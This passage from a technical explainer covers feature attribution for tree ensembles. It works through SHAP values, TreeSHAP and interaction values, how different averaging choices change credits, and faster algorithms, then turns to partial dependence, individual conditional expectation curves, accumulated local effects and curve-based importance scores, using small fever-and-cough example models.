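| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

With $M$ variables there are $M!$ orders. The variables in $S$ come first, followed immediately by variable $i$, in $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!$ of them. Collecting those orders gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

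$N$ is the set of all variables. Lundberg and colleagues justify the formula by three properties. Local accuracy means that the average prediction plus the credits equals the prediction being explained. For Model A, the average is 20 and the credits are 30 and 30, which add up to the prediction of 80. Missingness means that a variable with no recorded value gets no credit. Saabas values have these two properties but not the third, consistency.

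Consistency requires that if a change to the model raises a variable's contribution or leaves it the same, whichever other variables are already known, the variable's credit must not fall. From Model A to Model B, cough's contribution rises from 20 to 25 when nothing else is known and from 40 to 45 when fever is known, so its credit must not fall. Fever's contributions stay at 20 and 40, so its credit must not change, but its Saabas value doubles.

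Only the Shapley value satisfies all of these requirements. Two variables are enough to show why. Any table like the one for Models A and B is a sum of four amounts: a baseline, what fever adds by itself, what cough adds by itself, and an extra amount that appears only when both are known. In Model A all four amounts are 20. Cough plays no part in the 20 that fever adds by itself, so that amount must go to fever, and cough must likewise get its own 20. Both variables contribute to the extra 20 in the same way, so a method that treats variables alike must give each of them half, for a total of 30 each. In Model B the amounts are 25, 20, 25 and 20, so fever gets 30 and cough gets 35. With more variables, each group has its own extra amount, which its members share equally.

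The equal split is a convention about fairness, and Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people share it. They showed Model A's tree to 34 people recruited online, told them that one person's risk had risen from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split. Some people gave fever more credit, and a smaller number gave cough more, as Saabas values do. Because the two symptoms have identical roles in Model A, this is weak evidence about harder cases. The 2019 paper extended the study to 12 simple scenarios, and Shapley-based credits matched the consensus answer in all of them.

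In a large forest, Saabas and SHAP values are often similar because different trees use the variables in different orders. Lundberg and colleagues show that Saabas values converge to SHAP values as the number of trees approaches infinity, if the trees are random and fully grown and the variables are yes-or-no. This result does not cover boosted trees, which are neither random nor fully grown.

SHAP values can be negative. In Model A, a patient with fever but no cough has a predicted risk of 0, and the credits are +10 for fever and −30 for the absence of cough. Averaging the absolute values over all patients gives a score for the whole dataset. Fever scores 20 in both models, and cough scores 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B. The score therefore ranks cough first in Model B, as permutation importance did. But it uses no outcomes, so a variable the model has learned to use by mistake gets full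 credit.

### Separating out the interaction

Fever's SHAP value of 30 combines 20 points that it adds by itself with half of the 20 that depend on cough. Lundberg and colleagues separate these with SHAP interaction values:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2(M-1)} \sum_{S:\; i,j \notin S} \binom{M-2}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the difference between two differences, as in the test for interaction between two yes-or-no variables, but it applies to expected predictions. The 2 in the denominator divides the joint part equally between $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$. A variable's main effect for this prediction is what remains of its SHAP value:

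$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}$$

With only two variables, $S$ must be the empty set. The joint part is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20 in Model A and 90 − 45 − 50 + 25 = 20 in Model B, and each variable gets 10 of it.

| Part of the prediction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 20 | 25 |
| Main effect of fever | 20 | 20 |
| Main effect of cough | 20 | 25 |
| Joint part credited to fever | 10 | 10 |
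| Joint part credited to cough | 10 | 10 |
| Prediction | 80 | 90 |

The same test gave an interaction of 80 when it compared patients who have a symptom with patients who don't. SHAP compares a patient with an average in which half the patients have each symptom, so for a patient with both symptoms the joint part shrinks to 80 × ½ × ½ = 20. It is also +20 for a patient with neither symptom and −20 for a patient with only one. These values average zero, so to score a pair over a dataset you have to average their absolute values. Their mean square is 400, which is also the interaction's contribution to Model A's variance.

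### How TreeSHAP avoids the exponential sum

The Shapley formula needs $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the variables, and 30 variables have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and colleagues start from a slow method of finding $v(S)$ for one tree. At a split on a variable in $S$, the method follows the branch that matches the patient's value. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. For cough alone in Model A, it follows both branches of the fever split with weight ½ each, then the cough branch, which gives ½ × 80 + ½ × 0 = 40. Repeating this for every subset takes $O(TL2^M)$ time for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and $M$ variables.

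TreeSHAP gets the same values from one pass through each tree. It can do this because each variable on the path to a leaf multiplies the leaf's weight by one of two numbers. If variable $j$ is unknown, the number is $z_j$, the share of training rows that took this branch. Otherwise it is $o_j$, which is 1 if the patient's value leads down this branch and 0 if it doesn't.

1. At each split, it adds the variable to a record of the path, with its $z$ and $o$. The record also holds the total weight of the subsets of each size. It has to keep the sizes apart because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size.
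2. If the variable already appears higher up the path, the algorithm first removes the old entry and multiplies its $z$ and $o$ into the new one. Each variable therefore appears only once.
3. At a leaf with value $b$, it takes each variable $i$ on the path in turn, removes it from the record and adds up the remaining weights to get $w$. It then adds $w\,(o_i - z_i)\,b$ to that variable's SHAP value.

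For the patient with both symptoms, only one leaf in Model A has a nonzero value. Both variables on its path have $z = ½$ and $o = 1$. To find fever's credit, we remove fever from the path, which leaves only cough. Cough is unknown in half the orders and known in the other half, so $w = ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾$. Fever's credit is ¾ × (1 − ½) × 80 = 30.

In Model B, leaves the patient never reaches also count. The leaf for both symptoms, with the value 90, adds 33.75 to each variable. The leaf for cough without fever, with the value 10, counts because the patient might reach it if you didn't know about the fever. It adds 1.25 to cough and −3.75 to fever, which brings the totals to 35 for cough and 30 for fever.

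A path in a tree of depth $D$ contains at most $D$ variables, and removing one from the record takes about $D$ steps, so the work per leaf is proportional to $D^2$. Because an ensemble is a sum of trees, its SHAP values are the sums of the trees' SHAP values, and the total work for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each is $O(TLD^2)$. For $M$ variables, $D^2$ replaces the factor $2^M$, and it is only 100 for a tree of depth 10. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 variables, in 0.08 seconds.

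Interaction values come from running the algorithm twice for each variable $j$, once treating $j$ as known and once as unknown. $\Phi_{ij}$ is half the resulting change in variable $i$'s credit. In Model A, fever's credit is 40 if you know about cough and 20 if you don't, so $\Phi_{ij}$ is 10. Computing these values multiplies the running time by the number of variables, $M$, to $O(TMLD^2)$.

The alternative is to approximate the Shapley formula using a random sample of subsets, which works for any model. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, on a kidney-disease dataset with 333 variables and 10,745 patient visits, low-error sampling would take almost two days of processor time for the SHAP values and more than three years for the interaction values.

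### Three ways to leave a variable unknown

The value $v(S)$ depends on how you average over the variables you don't know. The marginal average keeps the patient's values for the variables in $S$ and draws the others from the data, whether or not the combination is plausible:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x_S, X_{\setminus S})\big]$$

In practice, you copy the patient's known values onto every row of a background sample and average the predictions. The conditional average includes only rows that resemble the patient on the known variables:

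$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The TreeSHAP steps above use the path-dependent average, which weights each branch by its share of the training rows. The three averages agree for Models A and B because fever and cough are independent, but they differ if the two symptoms tend to occur together.

Suppose 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only fever and 10% have only cough. Model A still predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, so its average prediction is 32. For a patient with both symptoms, there are 48 points to divide, and the three averages give these results.

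| Averaging | Fever, main effect | Cough, main effect | Joint part | SHAP: fever | SHAP: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 8 | 8 | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional | 32 | 32 | −16 | 24 | 24 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on fever first | 32 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on cough first | 8 | 32 | 8 | 12 | 36 |

Fever and cough have the same role in the function and in the data, so they should get equal credit, but path-dependent averaging divides the credit unequally. When only fever is known, a tree that splits on fever first averages over cough among patients with fever, 80% of whom have a cough. When only cough is known, the same tree averages over fever among all patients, 50% of whom have a fever, because the split on fever comes first. A tree that splits on cough first makes identical predictions but divides the credit differently.

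The joint part is 32 with marginal averaging and −16 with conditional averaging. With conditional averaging, each symptom makes the other more likely, so learning about the second adds less than it would alone. Each symptom adds little with marginal averaging until you know about the other. The two kinds of averaging give this patient the same SHAP values only because the symptoms are symmetric. For a patient with fever alone, the SHAP values of fever and cough are +4 and −36 with marginal averaging and +16 and −48 with conditional averaging.

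Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, built two trees to show that a real training algorithm could run into this problem. Both trees compute the same function of two variables, which equals 2.03 when $X_2$ is negative, 1 when only $X_1$ is negative and 2 when both are positive. One tree splits on $X_2$ first and then, on the positive side, on $X_1$. The other splits on $X_1$ first and then on $X_2$ on both sides. They chose the data frequencies so that the first split reduces the training error by almost the same amount in both trees, so a small change in the data could decide which tree the algorithm grows.

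For the 27% of rows where only $X_1$ is negative, the prediction is 1 and the average is 1.74. Path-dependent SHAP values attribute more of the difference to $X_1$ in the first tree (−0.49 against −0.25) and more to $X_2$ in the second (−0.29 against −0.45). Marginal averaging gives −0.40 for $X_1$ and −0.35 for $X_2$ in both trees, because it depends only on the function the trees compute. Filom and colleagues also show that, as the dataset grows, path-dependent averages do not converge to the marginal averages or to the conditional ones, which the 2018 algorithm was meant to estimate.

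Conditional averaging can credit a variable that the model never uses, if that variable is correlated with one the model does use, and conditional averages are hard to estimate from data. Marginal averaging never credits an unused variable, but it evaluates the model on implausible combinations of values. The choice between them therefore matters most when variables are correlated. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such methods, conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, and recommend that studies report which kind of averaging they used.

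Marginal averaging also takes more computation. Filom and colleagues report that its version of TreeSHAP takes $O(TL)$ time multiplied by the number of background rows. The software's documentation recommended 100 to 1,000 rows, and a small background sample makes the values noisy. CatBoost is a boosting program whose trees use the same split across each level. For its ensembles, Filom and colleagues derived a formula that needs no background sample. It calculates the credits for every leaf in advance from the training shares stored in the trees, so explaining a new prediction only requires looking up one leaf per tree.

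### Larger groups and faster algorithms

Pairs may not be enough, since three or more variables can act jointly. The Shapley interaction index extends the same calculation to a group $S$ of any size:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{1}{(M-|S|+1)\binom{M-|S|}{|T|}} \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

For a pair, this is the total of the two SHAP interaction values, which is 20 in Model A. For three variables, the inner sum measures how much the interaction between two of them changes when you learn the third. The scores for groups of different sizes do not add up to the prediction, so analysts usually adjust them with a method called n-SII (also k-SII) to make them add up.

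*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes these scores for groups of any size in one pass through each tree. It replaces TreeSHAP's record of the path with a polynomial. For each variable $j$ on the path to a leaf, let $q_j = o_j / z_j$, the factor by which the leaf's weight changes when you learn that variable. Multiplying the terms $(q_j + y)$ for all the variables on the path gives a polynomial in $y$, and each coefficient is the sum of the contributions of all subsets of one size.

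In a model of California house prices, ordinary SHAP values attributed an increase in one house's predicted price to latitude. The interaction scores attributed most of that increase to latitude and longitude jointly, because the exact location mattered rather than latitude by itself.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, avoid tracking subsets by size. Suppose you know each of the other variables with probability $p$, independently. For a leaf with value $b$, the expected effect of learning variable $i$ is

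$$b \prod_j z_j \cdot (q_i - 1) \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p + p\,q_j)$$

Averaging this over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the SHAP value. In Model A, the leaf for both symptoms has $b \prod z_j = 80 × ¼ = 20$, and both variables have $q = 2$. The expression for fever is 20 × (1 + $p$), which averages 30. The expression for the pair is 20 × 1 × 1, so the joint part is 20 for any $p$.

The expression is a polynomial in $p$, so a computer can find its exact average by evaluating it at a few well-chosen values of $p$, about half as many as there are distinct variables on the path. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight values were enough to reach the limit of ordinary floating-point precision, even for deep trees. Using a fixed number of values also suits processors that apply one instruction to several numbers at once.

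The method was timed against existing code on 12 XGBoost models. All but the last two rows of the results compare it with XGBoost's versions of TreeSHAP.

| Task | Processor | Speed relative to existing code |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | CPU | 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast |
| SHAP values | GPU | 1.8 to 6.9 times as fast |
| Pairwise interactions | CPU | 3.8 to 58 times as fast |
| Pairwise interactions | GPU | 0.4 to 6.6 times as fast |
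| Groups of three, against TreeSHAP-IQ | CPU | 19 to 26 times as fast |
| Groups of six, against TreeSHAP-IQ | CPU | about 1,200 times as fast |

The smallest gain was for a model of 10 small trees, which already took just 3 milliseconds for 1,000 rows. For 10,000 trees trained on small images of clothing, the time for 1,000 rows fell from 51.8 to 5.6 seconds. The older GPU code was still faster for pairwise interactions on three of the 11 models that could be compared. The figure for groups of six comes from one row of one model, with both methods written in Python.

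TreeSHAP also loses accuracy in very deep trees, because it adds and subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel. In the hardest test, its credits stopped adding up to the prediction beyond a depth of 32, while the new method's credits stayed accurate. XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version of the new method to replace TreeSHAP in the release after 3.2.0. The new method still uses path-dependent averaging, so it gives the same unequal credits in the fever example, but computes them faster.

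*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same integral to any model, including trees, whose predictions are sums of products with one factor per variable. It supports marginal averaging over a background sample. The user sets a maximum error, and the method calculates beforehand how many values of $p$ will guarantee it. On a survival-analysis problem with 396,065 variables, exact credits took about five minutes per prediction on a GPU, and allowing an error of one millionth cut that to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee covers the averaging over $p$ but not rounding errors or the error from using a small background sample.

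### The same score for different behaviour

A SHAP interaction value gives the size and direction of a joint effect, but different situations can produce the same value. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, gives an example with two independent variables, each equally likely to be high or low. Suppose the model predicts 1 when either variable is high, and both are high. The variables substitute for each other, and the joint part is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Now suppose the model predicts 1 only when both are high, and only the first is high. The low variable cancels the effect of the high one, and the joint part is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25.

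Oh's method separates a variable's standalone effect from its interaction effect by changing the variable in two settings. The standalone effect is the average change in the prediction when you copy the variable's value from the row you are explaining into background rows. The in-context effect is the average change when you restore that value in the explained row after replacing it with background values. The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. The method also measures the other variables' effect without this one, and uses these quantities to give each variable one of six labels.

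| Label | What happens to the variable's effect |
|---|---|
| Inactive | It is negligible both alone and in context |
| Standalone | It is about the same alone and in context |
| Amplified | The other variables strengthen it |
| Redundant | The other variables weaken it and supply at least half of the lost effect themselves |
| Gated | The other variables weaken it or switch it off without replacing it |
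| Reversed | The other variables reverse its direction |

In Model A, with fever and cough independent again, fever has a standalone effect of 20 and an in-context effect of 40 for a patient with both symptoms, so it is amplified. For a patient with fever but no cough, the standalone effect is still 20, but the in-context effect is 0 because the prediction is 0 with or without the fever. With only two variables, the SHAP value is the average of the two effects, so fever gets +10 for this patient even though it is gated.

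Oh tested the labels on random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks trained on functions with known behaviour. The labels were right in 86% to 88% of cases. Rules that used only the sign and size of interaction values were right in about half and never identified redundant or gated variables. This advantage comes mainly from measuring what the other variables do. When Oh added the other variables' total credit to a set of Shapley interaction scores, the same labelling rules were 84% to 91% accurate. With exact SHAP interaction values from TreeSHAP, the rules were 77% to 81% accurate and missed most of the reversed cases.

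In a random forest predicting medical insurance charges, the method found a pattern that would not be visible in a single score. Smoking alone raised the predicted charge by an average of about $18,800 for smokers in the test sample. The other variables added roughly $7,200 to that effect for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and subtracted about $8,800 for the other smokers. The $7,200 is an average over only seven people, and all three figures describe the fitted model.

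Oh acknowledges several limits. The method is no better than existing scores at finding which pairs interact, and TreeSHAP is much faster on tree ensembles. The labels depend on the smallest effect the user considers relevant. Labels from the fitted models agreed with labels from the true functions 95% of the time at the default threshold, but only 60% to 70% of the time at a tenth of that threshold. A label summarises how a variable interacts with all the others together, so it does not show which variables are involved or whether they interact in pairs or larger groups. Labels can also mislead when variables are correlated. When one variable was nearly a copy of another, XGBoost mostly used the original, and the copy was labelled "inactive" instead of "redundant" in 72% of cases. Nobody has yet tested whether the labels help people make better decisions.

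## How does the average prediction change as a variable changes?

SHAP values explain the prediction for one row at a time. To see how the average prediction changes with a variable, analysts often draw a partial dependence curve, which Friedman proposed in his 2001 paper on boosting. You set the variable to one value in every row, leave the other variables as they are, and average the model's predictions. Repeating this for a range of values gives the curve.

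With $X_{\setminus j}$ for all variables except $j$, the definition and its estimate from $N$ rows are

$$F_j(x_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x_j, X_{\setminus j})\big], \qquad \hat F_j(x_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_j, x_{i,\setminus j})$$

For two variables, you fix both and average over the rest:

$$\hat F_{jk}(x_j, x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_j, x_k, x_{i,\setminus jk})$$

If we set fever to "yes" for every patient in Model B, the half with a cough get a prediction of 90 and the other half get 0, so the average is 45. If we set fever to "no" for everyone, the same two halves get 10 and 0, and the average is 5.

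| Set for every patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 0 | 5 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| No cough | 0 | 0 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |

These models have only two variables, so fixing both leaves nothing to average over, and the two-variable partial dependence function is the model itself. The partial dependence values also match those in the SHAP calculation, because marginal averaging evaluates the same functions at one patient's values.

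Partial dependence averages the predictions after giving every patient a fever, which is different from averaging over only the patients who have one. In the data where the symptoms tend to occur together, 80% of patients with fever also have a cough, so Model A's average prediction for them is 64. Partial dependence is still 40, because half of all patients have a cough. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) calls the curve through averages like 64 a marginal plot and notes that it mixes a variable's effect with those of the variables correlated with it. Partial dependence avoids this, but it requires extrapolation.

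### Without an interaction, the curves add up

Friedman and Popescu use partial dependence to detect interactions. If two variables do not interact, their two-variable partial dependence function equals the sum of their one-variable functions, once you centre all three by subtracting each function's average over the data. The H-statistic measures how far a model departs from this equality.

To prove the property, write $x_r$ for all the variables other than $j$ and $k$. If $j$ and $k$ do not interact, the model is the sum of a part that ignores $x_j$ and a part that ignores $x_k$:

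$$F(x) = a(x_k, x_r) + b(x_j, x_r)$$

1. Fix both variables and average over $x_r$. Each part becomes a function of one variable, so $F_{jk}(x_j, x_k) = A(x_k) + B(x_j)$.
2. Fix only $x_j$. The part $b$ averages to the same $B(x_j)$ as before, and $a$, which ignores $x_j$, averages to a constant. So $F_j(x_j) = B(x_j) + c$, and by the same reasoning $F_k(x_k) = A(x_k) + c'$.
3. Centre the functions. This removes the constants and leaves $A$ and $B$ minus their own averages on both sides, so the centred $F_{jk}$ equals the centred $F_j$ plus the centred $F_k$.

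The derivation does not assume that the variables are independent. The property also holds exactly for the estimates because every average is taken over the same rows. *Function Trees* (2024) likewise notes that the result depends only on the function, not on the distribution of the data.

Partial dependence curves need to be centred before they are added, because each uncentred curve includes the overall average. In the additive house-price model from Molnar's book, suppose the four combinations of size and location are equally common, so the average price is 225,000. The partial dependence is 175,000 for a small house and 200,000 for a bad location. These add up to 375,000, but the model predicts 150,000 for a small house in a bad location. After centring, the two effects are −50,000 and −25,000, and their sum, −75,000, is the difference between the prediction and the average.

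Model A fails the test. For a patient with both symptoms, the centred prediction is 80 − 20 = 60, but the centred curves for fever and cough add up to only 20 + 20 = 40. The remaining 20 is the joint effect, which SHAP interaction values divided between the two variables. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, use the same subtraction to split a model into main effects, pair effects and joint effects of three or more variables. They recommend reporting all of these effects, because a partial dependence curve shows only a variable's main effect, while a SHAP value combines it with the variable's shares of the joint effects.

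Two variables can interact even when their two-variable partial dependence function shows no interaction. Suppose a model multiplies three independent variables, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Any two of them interact, but the third reverses the sign of that interaction in half the rows. The two-variable function is therefore zero everywhere, and the test detects no interaction.

### Effects that cancel in the average

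One-variable curves can also hide an effect completely. Let $F(x) = x_1 x_2$, where both variables average zero. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is $x_1$ times the average of $x_2$, which is zero for every value of $x_1$. Both curves are flat, although changing either variable changes almost every prediction. The same happens in a model of the two coins, where the average prediction is 0.5 whichever way you set one coin.

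Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, avoid this by leaving out the averaging. They draw one curve per row, called an individual conditional expectation curve, which shows how that row's prediction changes when you vary one variable and hold its others fixed:

$$\hat F_j^{(i)}(x_j) = F(x_j, x_{i,\setminus j})$$

The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. If the model is additive in the variable, the curves differ only in height. Curves that diverge or cross are evidence of an interaction. In Model A, adding a fever raises the prediction from 0 to 80 for patients with a cough and leaves it at 0 for patients without one, so the average rises from 0 to 40, which doesn't describe either group.

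In one simulation, the outcome falls by 5 for each unit increase in $X_2$ when $X_3$ is negative and rises by 5 otherwise. Boosted trees fitted to 1,000 rows gave a nearly flat partial dependence curve for $X_2$, but the individual curves formed two clear groups, one rising and one falling.

The curves can be hard to compare because they often start at different heights. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also plot centred curves, subtracting from each curve its value at a reference point, such as the variable's minimum. In Model B, the prediction rises from 10 to 90 for a patient with a cough and stays at 0 for one without. The centred curves rise by 80 and by 0, just as in Model A, because the extra 10 points for cough do not depend on fever. A third version plots the slope of each curve. If the slopes vary a lot at some value of the variable, the interaction is concentrated there. In the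 simulation, the slopes for $X_3$ varied most within 0.025 of zero, where its effect switches.

They also applied the method to 156 patients in a depression trial who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Their model was a sum of trees fitted by a Bayesian method. On average, its predictions hardly differed between the treatments. But switching treatment changed individual patients' predicted scores by between −3 and +3 points, a spread of almost 20% of the range of scores in the trial. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

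To check whether a pattern like this could come from an additive relationship, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 datasets without the interaction, refitted the model to each, and hid the real plot among the 19 new ones. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, that is evidence against an additive relationship at the 5% level. The depression plot stood out clearly. In data on white wine, the plot for acidity was much harder to tell from the others.

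Individual curves show that a variable interacts with others, but not which ones. You can colour the curves by a second variable, but you have to guess which one to try. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) automate the search by splitting the data as a decision tree does, choosing splits that make the curves within each region as similar in shape as possible. They then draw a separate partial dependence curve for each region. For a model of bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour of day had one shape on working days and another on other days. In Model A, a split on cough would give one region where fever adds 80 points and another where it adds nothing.

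### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative to partial dependence, accumulated local effects, never moves a row far from its actual values. The estimate has five steps:

1. Divide the variable's range into $K$ intervals that contain about equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row, predict twice, with the variable set to the upper and lower ends of the row's own interval. Keep the row's other values.
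3. Subtract the lower prediction from the upper one, and average these differences within each interval.
4. Starting from the lowest interval, add up the averages to get the height of the curve at each interval's upper end.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

With $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ for the ends of interval $k$, $n_k$ for the number of rows in it and $k(x)$ for the interval that contains $x$, steps 2 to 4 compute

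$$\hat g_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\; z_{k-1} < x_{ij} \le z_k} \big[F(z_k, x_{i,\setminus j}) - F(z_{k-1}, x_{i,\setminus j})\big]$$

The subtraction in step 3 removes the influence of correlated variables. If the model is $x_1 + x_2^2$, each row's $x_2^2$ appears in both of its predictions and cancels, leaving only the width of the interval. The curve for $x_1$ is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, however strongly the variables are correlated.

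Accumulated local effects can disagree with partial dependence when variables both interact and correlate. Suppose the model is $x_1 x_2$, the data are four rows with $(x_1, x_2)$ equal to (−1.5, −1), (−0.5, −1), (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 1), and the intervals for $x_1$ run from −2 to 0 and from 0 to 2. In the lower interval $x_2$ is −1, so raising $x_1$ from −2 to 0 lowers the prediction from 2 to 0. In the upper interval $x_2$ is 1, so raising $x_1$ from 0 to 2 raises the prediction from 0 to 2. The accumulated curve is therefore 0, −2 and 0 at $x_1$ = −2, 0 and 2, or 1, −1 and 1 after centring. Partial dependence is flat because $x_2$ averages zero over the four rows.

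Apley argues that it is unclear which curve is more meaningful. The U shape correctly describes how predictions change among rows like those in the data, but it depends on the correlation as well as the model. If the two variables were independent, both curves would be flat, so accumulated local effects can also fail to show an interaction. Apley advises looking at the two-variable function whenever an interaction is strong. To calculate its version of that function, the method divides the two variables' ranges into a grid. For each row in a cell, it uses predictions at the cell's four corners to calculate how much the change in prediction across one variable differs between the low and high ends of the other. It then averages these differences within each cell, accumulates the averages across the grid and removes the main effects.

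For a general model, accumulated local effects also need fewer predictions than partial dependence. An accumulated local effects curve for one variable takes two predictions per row, however many intervals it uses, while a partial dependence curve takes one per row for each point. With 50 points per variable, partial dependence needs 25 times as many predictions for one variable and 625 times as many for a pair.

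### Importance from the spread of the curve

A variable with a flat partial dependence curve seems to matter little. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, turned this idea into a score. For a continuous variable with $K$ distinct values $v_1, \dots, v_K$, the score is the standard deviation of the curve's heights:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\hat F_j(v_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\hat F_j(v_l)\Big]^2}$$

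For a categorical variable, the importance score is the curve's range divided by four, a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Fever scores 10 in both models, and cough scores 10 in Model A and 12.5 in Model B. Cough ranks first in Model B, as it does by average absolute SHAP value, and neither measure uses observed outcomes.

In a linear model whose variables are independent and uniform over the same range, each variable's score is proportional to the absolute value of its coefficient. Greenwell and colleagues simulated such a model with coefficients of 3 and −5, and the ratio of the scores was 1.65, compared with a true ratio of 1.67. In a boosted model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the top three variables were the same by this score as by gain, but two of them were in a different order.

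The scores for the two kinds of variable are not quite comparable. Model A's curve for fever is 0 for half the patients and 40 for the other half, so its standard deviation across patients is 20, twice the score of 10. The formula for continuous variables also counts each distinct value once, however many rows have it, so a few unusual values can have a large effect. Greenwell and colleagues acknowledge this problem with outliers and suggest using a more robust measure of spread.

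A more serious problem is that the score misses effects that cancel in the average. Each of the two coins scores zero. Greenwell and colleagues tested the score on a simulated outcome that contained an interaction between two variables. With a neural network, all five relevant variables scored higher than the five irrelevant ones. But the interacting variables ranged from 0 to 1 and also had main effects, so the test could not expose this weakness.

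Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, distinguish a variable's main effect from its total effect, which includes its interactions. They argue that an analyst should have both measures on the same scale, and that the total should never be smaller than the main effect and should equal it only when the model is additive in the variable. In Model A, the variance of fever's partial dependence curve is 400, which measures only its main effect. The interaction adds another 400, so fever's total effect is 800, the same as its refitting importance.

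Zhu and Apley's main-effect measure is the variance of the accumulated local effects curve. For the total effect, they take one row's difference from each interval, instead of averaging as in step 3, and link these differences into a path. They repeat this to get many paths, and the total effect is the variance over all the paths. If there is no interaction, the paths are identical and the two measures agree. In one of their examples, two independent variables range from 0 to 1 and the model is $x_1 + x_2 + 2(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5)$. With many rows, the main effect of $x_1$ is 1/12, or about 0.083, and its total effect is 1/9, or about 0.111.

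The result depends on which differences are linked into the same path. One option is to link the smallest differences from every interval into one path, the next smallest into another, and so on. Zhu and Apley found that this can exaggerate the total effect for random forests and boosted trees. The predictions of these models have small jumps, and sorting by size puts the upward jumps in some paths and the downward jumps in others. Their other method links rows with similar values of the remaining variables, so more of the noise cancels.

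### Exact curves without the repeated predictions

Calculating partial dependence directly is slow because each point on the curve requires a new prediction for every row. Friedman's 2001 paper included a fast method for trees, the path-dependent average that TreeSHAP later used, but this method is unreliable when variables are correlated.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, gives the exact average over the rows at a similar kind of speed. It starts from the fact that a tree is a sum over its leaves. For a set $S$ of fixed variables, each leaf contributes

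$$\text{leaf value} \times \mathbf{1}(x_S \text{ fits the leaf}) \times (\text{share of rows whose other values fit the leaf})$$

The share depends only on the background rows, which are the rows you average over. The indicator depends only on the row or grid point you are evaluating. FastPD therefore handles them separately:

1. It sends the background rows through the tree once. For every leaf and every subset of the variables on the path to it, it records which rows would reach the leaf if you ignored the splits on that subset.
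2. For each point to evaluate, it follows the matching branch at splits on fixed variables and both branches at the others. At each leaf it reaches, it multiplies the leaf's value by the stored share, then adds up the results.

In Model A, only the leaf for both symptoms has a nonzero value, 80. In the data with correlated symptoms, 50% of rows have a cough, and these are the rows that reach this leaf if you ignore the split on fever. The correct partial dependence at fever is therefore 80 × 0.5 = 40. The path-dependent shortcut gives 64 if the tree splits on fever first.

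Let $n_b$ be the number of background rows, $n_e$ the number of points to evaluate, $D$ the depth of the tree and $F$ the number of different variables it splits on. FastPD calculates every partial dependence function of one tree in $O(2^{D+F}(n_b + n_e))$ time. The version of TreeSHAP that averages over a background sample takes $O(D\,2^D n_b n_e)$. FastPD's running time grows with the sum of the two sample sizes rather than their product, but it doubles with each extra variable in the tree, so FastPD is best suited to shallow trees, such as those in most boosted models.

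Liu and colleagues timed the methods on an XGBoost model with 20 trees of depth 5 and seven variables, using the same rows as both background and evaluation points.

| Method | 1,000 rows | 8,000 rows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct averaging | 217 s | 13,722 s | All partial dependence functions |
| TreeSHAP with background rows | 4.86 s | 295 s | SHAP values |
| Algorithm by Zern and colleagues | under 0.2 s | 1.26 s | SHAP values |
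| FastPD | under 0.2 s | 1.26 s | All partial dependence functions |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.016 s | 0.09 s | Path-dependent SHAP values |

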